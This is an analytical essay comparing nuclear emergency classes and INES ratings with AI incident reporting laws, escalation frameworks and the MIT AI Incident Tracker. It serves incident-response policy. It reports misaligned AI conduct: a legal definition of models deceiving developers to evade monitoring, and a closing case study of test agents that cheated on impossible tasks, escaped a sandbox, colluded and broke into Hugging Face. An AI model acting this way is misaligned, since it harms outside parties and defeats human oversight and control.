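The rule for several reactors does not determine how to rate a later event at a plant that has already had a Level 7 accident. In August 2013, about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a storage tank at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, reportedly first rated the leak Level 1, then raised the rating to Level 3.

One reason to treat the leak as part of the original accident is that the accident caused it, since the water had become contaminated while cooling the melted fuel. Another is that Daiichi was still very far from normal operation in 2013, so it was early to treat the accident as closed. Separate ratings could also produce a long series of numbers for one clean-up, and each might sound like a new nuclear accident.

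There is a precedent for treating a leak as part of the original accident. In April 2011, far more radioactive water escaped into the sea from a pit near Unit 2, carrying an estimated 4,700 TBq. The Government of Japan's June 2011 list of ratings has no separate entry for that leak. It did not count towards Level 7 either, because that rating covered only releases to the air, so the public got no INES information about it.

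That outcome is a good reason to rate later leaks separately. Level 7 is the top of the scale, so a new event can never raise the original rating. Including the tank leak in the main accident would not have shown how serious the leak was. The leak also had its own immediate cause, a tank that failed more than two years after the tsunami, and a separate rating drew attention to how the operator was storing the water.

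A separate rating was probably the better choice, provided officials explained it as a Level 3 incident during the clean-up of a Level 7 accident. Without that explanation, people who remembered Level 7 from 2011 might have thought the plant had improved to Level 3, and people who had heard Level 1 a few days earlier might have thought it was rapidly getting worse.

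## Real-time triggers for AI events

A nuclear emergency class works because planners decide four things before an accident: what condition requires the class, who must declare it, how long they have to declare it, and what happens next. The table compares the main AI arrangements on these four points, as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Observable condition | Who must act | Deadline | Action fixed in advance |
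|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear emergency class | Instrument readings and visible events | The plant's operator | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify the state | Yes, for each class |
| Capability thresholds (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Test results for a model, not signs of an event | The developer | None during an event | Stronger safeguards for the model |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly harm that has already happened | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the report |
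| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer | 72 hours | Only the report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Harm that has already happened | The system's provider | 2 to 15 days | Investigation and correction, with no set measures |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Harm, or a serious security breach | Providers that signed | 2 to 15 days | Only the reports |
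| US–China incident channel | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

None of the AI arrangements fully works like an emergency class, which ties planned actions to an event. Capability thresholds come with planned actions, but events don't trigger them. The reporting laws do apply when an event happens, though they mostly don't specify what action to take.

### Capability thresholds grade a model

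OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework that calls for stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

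Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. The weapons thresholds distinguish models that could help someone make known weapons from models that could help create new ones. Those for AI research depend on how much of AI development a model could take over.

These thresholds somewhat resemble emergency action levels, because a test result leads to a planned response. But they grade what a model could do, even if nothing has gone wrong. A model can be rated Critical while it sits unused on a server. A model below every threshold can still cause an AI incident, such as the accidental deletion of a company's code. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists that deletion among recent harms.

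A capability threshold is therefore a third kind of grade, separate from an emergency class and a severity rating. Its closest nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's emergency preparedness category, which is based on the worst emergency a facility could plausibly cause. A large power reactor is in Category I whether it is running normally or melting down.

A hazard category is still useful in an emergency because it determines how much planning a site must do beforehand. Capability thresholds could do the same for AI. Regulators could require any developer with a model rated High to write action levels, name the people who can declare an emergency and rehearse the response.

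### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to harm such as death or injury.
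- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

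Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only the last of the four definitions can be met before anyone is harmed. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident. Under a similar rule, a nuclear operator could not declare a general emergency until radiation had injured someone outside the plant.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, so it will mostly cover events that have already hurt people and may soon hurt more.

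SB 53 also gives the state some earlier information. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help when a developer has missed something or doesn't want to disclose it.

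New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's definitions, but developers have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The US nuclear deadline runs from the first indications, but California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs may therefore get more time than one that checks them every hour.

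### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where the incident occurred. It generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 so far applies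 to little in practice.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

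The five-day rule covers the theft of model weights even if no one has used them yet. That makes it a better early warning than California's definition, although thieves could do a lot with the weights in five days.

Some of the EU's conditions, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, would be hard for an on-call engineer to apply quickly. Gomez and colleagues note that someone would first have to list every relevant obligation and work out how a breach of each would appear in a developer's data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they exclude moderate events, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

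They prefer the approach in the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, where the criteria for a major computer incident include affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or causing more than 24 hours of disruption. Staff can check such numbers quickly. But these criteria measure damage already done, so they would suit a report better than an emergency class.

### What a report sets in motion

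Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and publish a yearly summary, and the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break the law. A report does not oblige the state to contain the incident. Developers must describe their incident response systems in their published safety frameworks, as Brookings notes, but they choose the responses themselves.

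Once Article 73 applies, the provider will have to investigate and take corrective action without delay. The authority will have to take "appropriate measures", which could include taking a product off the market, within seven days of receiving the report. But officials would choose the measure after reading the report, and if everyone used the full time allowed, they could act as late as 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident.

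Most incident reporting serves purposes other than emergency response, so it would be unfair to call these laws failed emergency systems. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They distinguish systems that help an industry learn from those that hold companies accountable. Their list of what recipients do with reports includes sharing the information, disclosing it, carrying out an audit and taking regulatory action, but not emergency containment.

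US nuclear operators declare emergencies within minutes and also send the NRC written reports on many events within 60 days. California's 15-day AI incident report is much more like the written report, but AI has no faster system alongside it.

### A proposal modelled on nuclear power

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a faster regime based on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It covers only extreme threats, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and has three phases.

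In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid. If it then finds that the model is guiding someone through an attack on a substation, the claim is false and the developer must report the event, even if no power has been lost.

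In the rapid-response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. Both designate contacts, and the agency could run a 24-hour telephone line, as the NRC does. The agency coordinates containment if necessary. After an attack on the power grid, for example, it might bring together electricity companies and other agencies to restore power.

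In the last phase, after the immediate threat has passed, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model if it needs it. It can also require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega borrows an idea from nuclear power, that a company should report a weakened safeguard before any harm results. In 2024, for instance, the operator of a Connecticut plant notified the NRC because a secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Very little in SB 53 would cover an AI event of this kind.

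Unlike the nuclear emergency classes, the proposal has only one level, so the same duty covers a doubtful test result and an attack in progress, and the agency must work out which it faces. It also leaves the choice of containment measures until the event, whereas a nuclear site already has a plan for each class.

The 24-hour limit is probably too long as well. Ortega chose it partly to give developers time to consult experts and check the security case, but also warns that a cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid within hours. Nuclear operators avoid this delay by doing most of the consulting beforehand, when they write their action levels.

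The regime could miss serious events in two ways. First, developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim creates more events to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Second, the regime applies only after a public release. It would miss agents that escape from a developer's internal tests, as some did in 2026, unless developers also had to write a case for internal use.

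### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez and colleagues designed a framework for the narrower decision of whether an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. It applies eight criteria in sequence and ends in one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

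1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
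6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion is the closest to an emergency action level, because it can be met before any harm occurs. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado (2026) explain that there may be little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. They borrowed the idea for the criterion from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

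The researchers then tried the framework on ten incidents, considering what evidence was available at different times and how changing the facts would change the result. Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool.

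The framework worked less well for harms that build up from many small events. The image generator in the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. No single image reached the threshold for severity, so the case qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion grouped the images. SB 53 has no such rule, and its definition of a catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident".

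Grouping events requires data that no single company has. A person who misuses several chatbots may look harmless to each developer, and the pattern appears only when someone combines their records. Gomez and colleagues think developers could share anonymised data if they first agreed on definitions. But shared data would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases, because the developers' own systems showed no sign of them. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered those campaigns.

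The discarded cases show a weakness that the researchers don't stress. The framework discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It also discarded a school shooting because AI had not caused the attack, although OpenAI's systems had earlier flagged the shooter's violent conversations and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities.

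Both results make sense for a framework about AI incidents that need international coordination, but they would be bad rules for an emergency class. A nuclear operator that loses power doesn't have to establish the cause before declaring an emergency, and a developer that sees a credible threat to life shouldn't have to either. The framework allows for different levels of confidence about the cause, but putting this criterion first still makes delay more likely.

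The test is also fairly weak evidence that the framework would work in practice, because it used only ten cases and the framework's designers applied it themselves. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results, and suggest exercises with developers and governments. Such exercises would also show how long the eight criteria take to apply, which matters for a tool meant for emergencies.

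### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent attempt to link countries during an AI event has so far produced few details. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Less than a week later, after a summit between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments said they would set up a channel for incidents and continue talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Their statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

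The channel was still a plan in November. Before travelling to China for another summit, Bessent described it as one of the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* covered the main AI result reported from that summit, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN. Neither government appears to have announced by then that the channel was working.

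The US and China have not said publicly what counts as an incident for their planned AI channel or who will answer at each end. An investor raised both questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

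Triolo's trigger suits the channel's purpose better. One of the channel's main uses would be to assure the other country that an intrusion by an AI agent is not a deliberate attack, and that assurance is most useful in the first hours, before anyone knows the damage. If the governments wait for serious harm before using the channel, the affected country may already have retaliated. But unauthorised access could be common, so the governments would need some way to exclude trivial cases.

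Triolo also told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such federal law. A Californian developer could take 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, which may pass the report to Washington but doesn't have to. A hotline between the two governments is of little use if US officials haven't been told about an incident at an American company.

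Countries solved a similar problem after Chernobyl. Under a 1986 convention, a country must notify others that could be affected if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material across its borders in amounts that matter for safety. For AI, the US and China have so far agreed, in effect, only to have a communication channel, not on which events would require them to use it.

### Does AI have anything to trigger?

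It could be too early to ask for emergency classes for AI events. Nuclear engineers know roughly at what temperature fuel tubes burst, but nobody has an equivalent figure for loss of control over an AI model. Gomez and Machado find that definitions are weakest for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. Protective actions are also less obvious for AI than for nuclear events. Evacuation works because radiation becomes less dangerous with distance, but a copied model can run anywhere.

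This is a good argument against copying the nuclear scheme in full, but it doesn't rule out a simpler one. Developers can already stop a training run or a test, revoke a model's access to networks and passwords, suspend a customer's account and warn the owners of affected systems. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents had broken into outside systems, but it decided to do so after the fact, not under a rule that set the condition beforehand.

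Some indicators are clear enough to use now. For example, if an agent in a closed test connects to an outside computer that the test does not authorise, a symptom-based action level could require staff to stop the run, cut the agent's network access and warn the computer's owner within an hour. Staff wouldn't need to know whether the agent was misaligned, badly instructed or let out by a configuration error.

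The earlier calculation for evacuations suggests that developers should pause a test even on weak evidence, because pausing uses up only some staff time and computing. If a missed event would be 99 times as harmful as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the probability of an event is above 1%. Switching off a model that hospitals and businesses rely on does far more harm, so it needs stronger evidence. Emergency classes could reflect this, with internal pauses at the lowest class and a public shutdown only at the highest.

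The US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a precedent for stopping first and investigating later. Ortega notes that the US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Officials did not yet know how many aircraft the hijackers had taken.

Two kinds of event fit this approach poorly. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer can't switch off the copy, so only warnings and outside defences remain. Harms that build up slowly across millions of users have no moment at which to declare an emergency. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of these harms and escalating when it rises abnormally. A radiation monitor similarly gives an alarm above a set level, not at the first trace of radioactivity. But nobody yet knows the normal rate of most AI harms, and a few companies hold most of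 the data.

Someone must also have the authority to declare an emergency. Stopping a large training run could cost a company a lot of money, so an engineer on the night shift may want to ask an executive first. The executive's questions may then delay the decision, as questions from Japan's prime minister delayed the emergency declaration at Fukushima. Developers can avoid this delay by giving the engineer written authority to stop the run and agreeing not to punish a reasonable false alarm.

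## Severity scales for AI events after the fact

AI has nothing like an emergency class yet, but researchers have graded AI events in hindsight since at least 2021. Much of this work draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Tracker, run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to grade every incident in the database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

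### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Before grading an event, someone has to decide whether it counts. Experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on the definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

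- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also defines three terms for more serious cases. A serious AI incident involves a worse form of these harms, such as a death. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a whole society, possibly beyond its ability to cope. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to either. The OECD left countries room to decide what the terms cover, which suits lawmakers but makes the terms too coarse for grading events.

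*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws finer distinctions. In one of its examples, a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone another day.

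They also separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In 2020, for example, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. People can disagree about whether the fans who missed the game were harmed or just annoyed.

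The 2023 framework has no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left those for a later version.

### The tracker's five levels

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Simon Mylius describes adding levels to CSET's categories of harm and building the tool that became the tracker. His scale had ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms. The current version has 13, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation.

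A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used an adapted version of the scale. Its criteria for three of the categories are as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or a brief local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2: Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Up to a city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
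| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4: Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Several cities without power, or a national internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion |

Level 5, catastrophic, presumably starts where Level 4 ends.

The financial column is already logarithmic. Each level starts at 100 times the loss of the one below, compared with a factor of about ten for INES. The physical column is less regular, since Level 3 stops at 99 casualties but Level 4 runs from 100 to 1 million. A plane crash can therefore get the same grade as a disaster that kills most of a large city.

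### How a language model assigns the grades

In Mylius's original tool, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet) first summarised the reports of each incident, listed the harms and classified the type of risk. It then graded the severity of each harm in a separate request. That request included only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misclassify incidents. The model wrote a short justification for every decision so that people could trace mistakes.

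The evidence that these grades match human judgement is limited. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents were graded one or two levels away from where a person would put them. These errors were more common in categories defined by words, such as civil rights, than in those defined by numbers. An error of one level in financial loss can mean a loss 100 times larger or smaller, so a 20% error rate matters to anyone relying on a single grade. It matters less for broad patterns, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction.

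The company Arcola AI now builds and runs the grading system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on one page of its website that the tool's grades match expert consensus about as well as two experts' grades match each other, and that an article is forthcoming. It says on another page, *How is AI harming us?*, that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Until the article appears, Mylius's 20% is the most concrete figure, although it applies to an older version.

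Tests of similar tools give mixed results. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a model with human raters on injuries involving autonomous vehicles. The average kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. But the researchers compared only a handful of pairs, and they call the test a sanity check. In an earlier trial, reported in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), ChatGPT did worse than people. On a different measure, its overlap with human coders was about 0.55, while the coders scored 0.65 to 0.78 with each other.

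Most grades in the tracker are low. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed its 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were at Level 1 and ten were at Level 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 probably involved no financial loss.

Summary statistics built on these grades can mislead. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly each category's incidents were spread across the five levels, and suggested that the most uneven categories might deserve closer attention. Environmental harm came first, with an index of 0.461, but their formula gives about 0.462 when every incident has the same grade, whatever that grade is. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has ever scored above Level 1 for direct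 environmental damage. Environmental harm tops the list because nearly all of its grades are negligible. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high index alone does not mean greater severity.

### Grading the Boeing 737 Max crashes

One entry in the tracker's data is dated 2018 and lists airline passengers and crew as the people harmed. It is almost certainly the two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in which automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Hoffmann and Frase report that the crashes killed 346 people and destroyed both aircraft. On the criteria above, the grades would be:

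- **Physical harm:** Level 4, because the number of deaths is between 100 and 1 million. The tracker gives the same grade.
- **Property damage:** probably Level 4. The bands are the same as for financial loss, and two new airliners were probably worth more than $100 million together.
- **Malicious content:** Level 1, because there was none. The tracker agrees here too.

The tracker doesn't combine these into an official overall grade, but its charts can sort incidents by the highest grade in any category. Under that rule, which INES also uses, the crashes are Level 4.

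Many people would not call the flight-control software in this example AI. Hoffmann and Frase describe it as an algorithmic system and let each user of their framework decide what counts as AI. A stricter definition, chosen before grading, would remove one of the deadliest entries from the data.

Treating the two crashes as one incident is also a choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from three databases and used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. Its rules count separate occurrences of the same kind as separate incidents, so the crashes might have been counted as two. Each killed more than 100 people, so each would still be Level 4. But if each had killed 60, they would be two Level 3 incidents when counted separately or one Level 4 incident when counted together. Japan faced the same problem with its three damaged reactors.

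### Harms without a common unit

INES has a common unit for large releases, the iodine-131 equivalent. AI harms include deaths, lost money, discrimination and stolen data, and no single physical quantity measures them all.

Anyone who sorts incidents by their highest grade assumes that the same level means equally bad harm in different categories, which Mylius does not claim. The implied exchange rates between casualties and money are strange, and nobody intended them. Level 4 starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty, and ends at 1 million casualties or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per casualty.

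The experts who designed INES also had to compare different kinds of harm, and they placed both several deaths and a melted core at Level 5. But they had only a few kinds to compare, all from a single cause. The designers of an AI scale would have to decide, for example, how many wrongful arrests are as serious as a death.

Some serious events also get moderate grades because their harm is spread over several categories. Gomez and colleagues tested quantified criteria on two cases, the sexualised images produced by Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine scores across categories. The tracker's new category for psychological harm should help with the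 second case, but the tracker still leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

### Near misses and failures of control

INES rates failures of defence in depth separately, up to Level 3. The tracker grades only harm, so an AI agent that escapes every control but hurts nobody could get the same grade as a chatbot that gives a harmless bad answer. The hole in the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a Level 3 incident on INES, would be Level 1 for physical harm on the tracker's scale.

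Gomez and colleagues found a milder case of this in a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. The actual harm was Level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm. A separate criterion for near misses captured this danger, which the severity grade did not reflect.

CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, had five severity levels, from negligible to critical, which are listed in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. An incident was "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were, so a near miss got the same grade as an accident. CSET's annotators graded about 100 incidents, rating 46 negligible and 6 severe, and counted 15 near misses.

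INES caps the grade a near miss can receive, which is better than ignoring near misses or grading them as if the worst had happened. Ignoring them hides failures that people could learn from before they cause harm. Grading them by the worst outcome is especially risky for AI, because people disagree widely about what that outcome is. Someone who thinks a runaway model could kill everyone might grade any loss of control as critical, while someone who thinks this impossible might grade it negligible. A cap limits how much that disagreement can affect the grade.

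The INES method of counting the safety provisions that still worked would be harder to apply to AI events. Suppose an agent breaks out of a closed test. Raters could ask whether it still lacked the passwords it needed, whether staff were watching its activity, and whether they could have stopped it in time. But these protections may not be independent, since an agent that can steal a password may also be able to switch off the monitoring.

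An AI scale could start with a simpler rule that sets a minimum grade whenever an agent reaches a system its developer had not authorised. Ortega notes that US guidelines for biological research similarly count any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

### Who assigns the grade

AI events have no equivalent of the INES national officer. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review the report, and then a language model grades it. A developer may also publish its own account of how serious an event was. If the two differ, no one has the authority to decide between them.

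The IAEA asks in its 2014 guide that whoever rates an event has the right knowledge, practises regularly and is trusted. The tracker has graded about 1,600 incidents, which is more practice than any national officer has. It also has no obvious stake in making a particular company look good. It grades every incident in its database, whereas Wheatley and colleagues could find INES levels for fewer than half of the nuclear events they studied.

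The tracker is limited to public reports, which rarely include technical details of the AI system, and in 2023 more than 99% of the database's reports were in English. It therefore probably misses most incidents that the English-language press did not cover, including failures that companies found and fixed internally. A developer could see far more in its own logs, but it would be grading the severity of its own incidents.

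A national officer for AI could have access to evidence from inside the developer and still be somewhat independent of it. Regulators in California and the EU will already receive incident reports from developers, so they could grade the events when they review the reports. They would need staff who understand the systems, and a rule for events in which the developer, the computers and the victims are in different countries.

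### Proposals for a common scale

A brief search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no explicit proposal for an INES-like scale for past AI events. The nearest match is Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do with It*, which takes its name from the scale astronomers use for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The AI scale would grade possible future threats by severity and by likelihood within 10 and 30 years, using partly logarithmic likelihood bands from below 0.01% to above 50%. It could help people argue about forecasts, but it does not grade past events.

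Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, do propose levels for past events, though only in areas such as telecommunications and energy:

- **Low:** minor interruptions or brief slowdowns
- **Moderate:** regional outages or partly degraded service
- **High:** significant disruption or major loss of service
- **Critical:** nationwide outages or complete system failure

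These levels have no numbers attached, so two raters could easily disagree about whether a disruption was moderate or high.

One argument for a common scale is that it would give people shared terms for severity. Agarwal and Nene found that neither of the two main public databases had a field for severity. A count of incidents gives the football camera's error the same weight as a plane crash, so a record number of AI incidents is weak evidence that AI is doing more damage.

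A scale would also allow comparisons over time. An automated grader has an advantage over INES here, because researchers can regrade every old incident whenever the criteria change. But the comparisons would still include only the incidents people chose to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the number of negligible incidents of toxic and malicious content has fallen in each of the past seven years. The content may have become worse, or people may have stopped reporting the mild cases.

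The objection about false precision has some force. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that reports of AI incidents are unavoidably uncertain, including about the extent and severity of the harm. A single-digit grade hides that uncertainty. Raters could reduce the problem by using wording the IAEA now recommends, such as "at least Level 3", and by publishing the reason for each grade.

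A more serious danger is that companies would press for low grades. The IAEA has seen this with INES. Some nuclear operators put graphs of their ratings in annual reports, and others included the number of events at certain levels in performance-related schemes. The IAEA warns that the resulting pressure to justify a lower rating can lead to a wrong rating or a long argument about a trivial difference. Operators and regulators can spend a lot of time debating whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1, even though the message to the public is the same.

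AI developers would have similar incentives if customers, insurers or investors started comparing their grades. A company with a loss of around $1 million would want the estimate to fall just below that figure, so that the event was graded Level 2. The company would also hold most of the evidence. Critics and competitors might push for higher grades, as the IAEA says regulators sometimes do.

The IAEA's examples of good practice suggest a partial remedy, since they include reporting rules and follow-up actions that do not depend on INES ratings. If an AI developer had to report an event and fix its cause regardless of the grade, it would gain less by arguing for a lower grade. The IAEA also advises against using ratings to choose which events to learn from, because even a Level 0 event can reveal a weakness.

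There is probably no full solution to the problem of comparing different kinds of harm, but raters could avoid making it worse by publishing two grades. The first would rate the worst harm and name its type. The second would rate how badly control had failed and would have a ceiling, as in INES. Ratings such as "Level 4 for deaths" or "Level 1 for harm, Level 3 for loss of control" are longer than a single number, but they would give the public much more information about what happened.

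## The July 2026 AI agent attack on Hugging Face, graded both ways

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for ways to cheat, got out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the test was scored.

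The emergency classes and severity grades below are an illustration, not anyone's official rating.

### Who could see what

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the attack itself in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

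| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, take passwords and keys, and copy private code | Hugging Face detects an intrusion early that week but can't tell whose agents they are. OpenAI has the agents' records but doesn't know about the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public learns that an AI agent system did it, but not which one |
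| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible | The two companies; the public learns the next day |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | The public |
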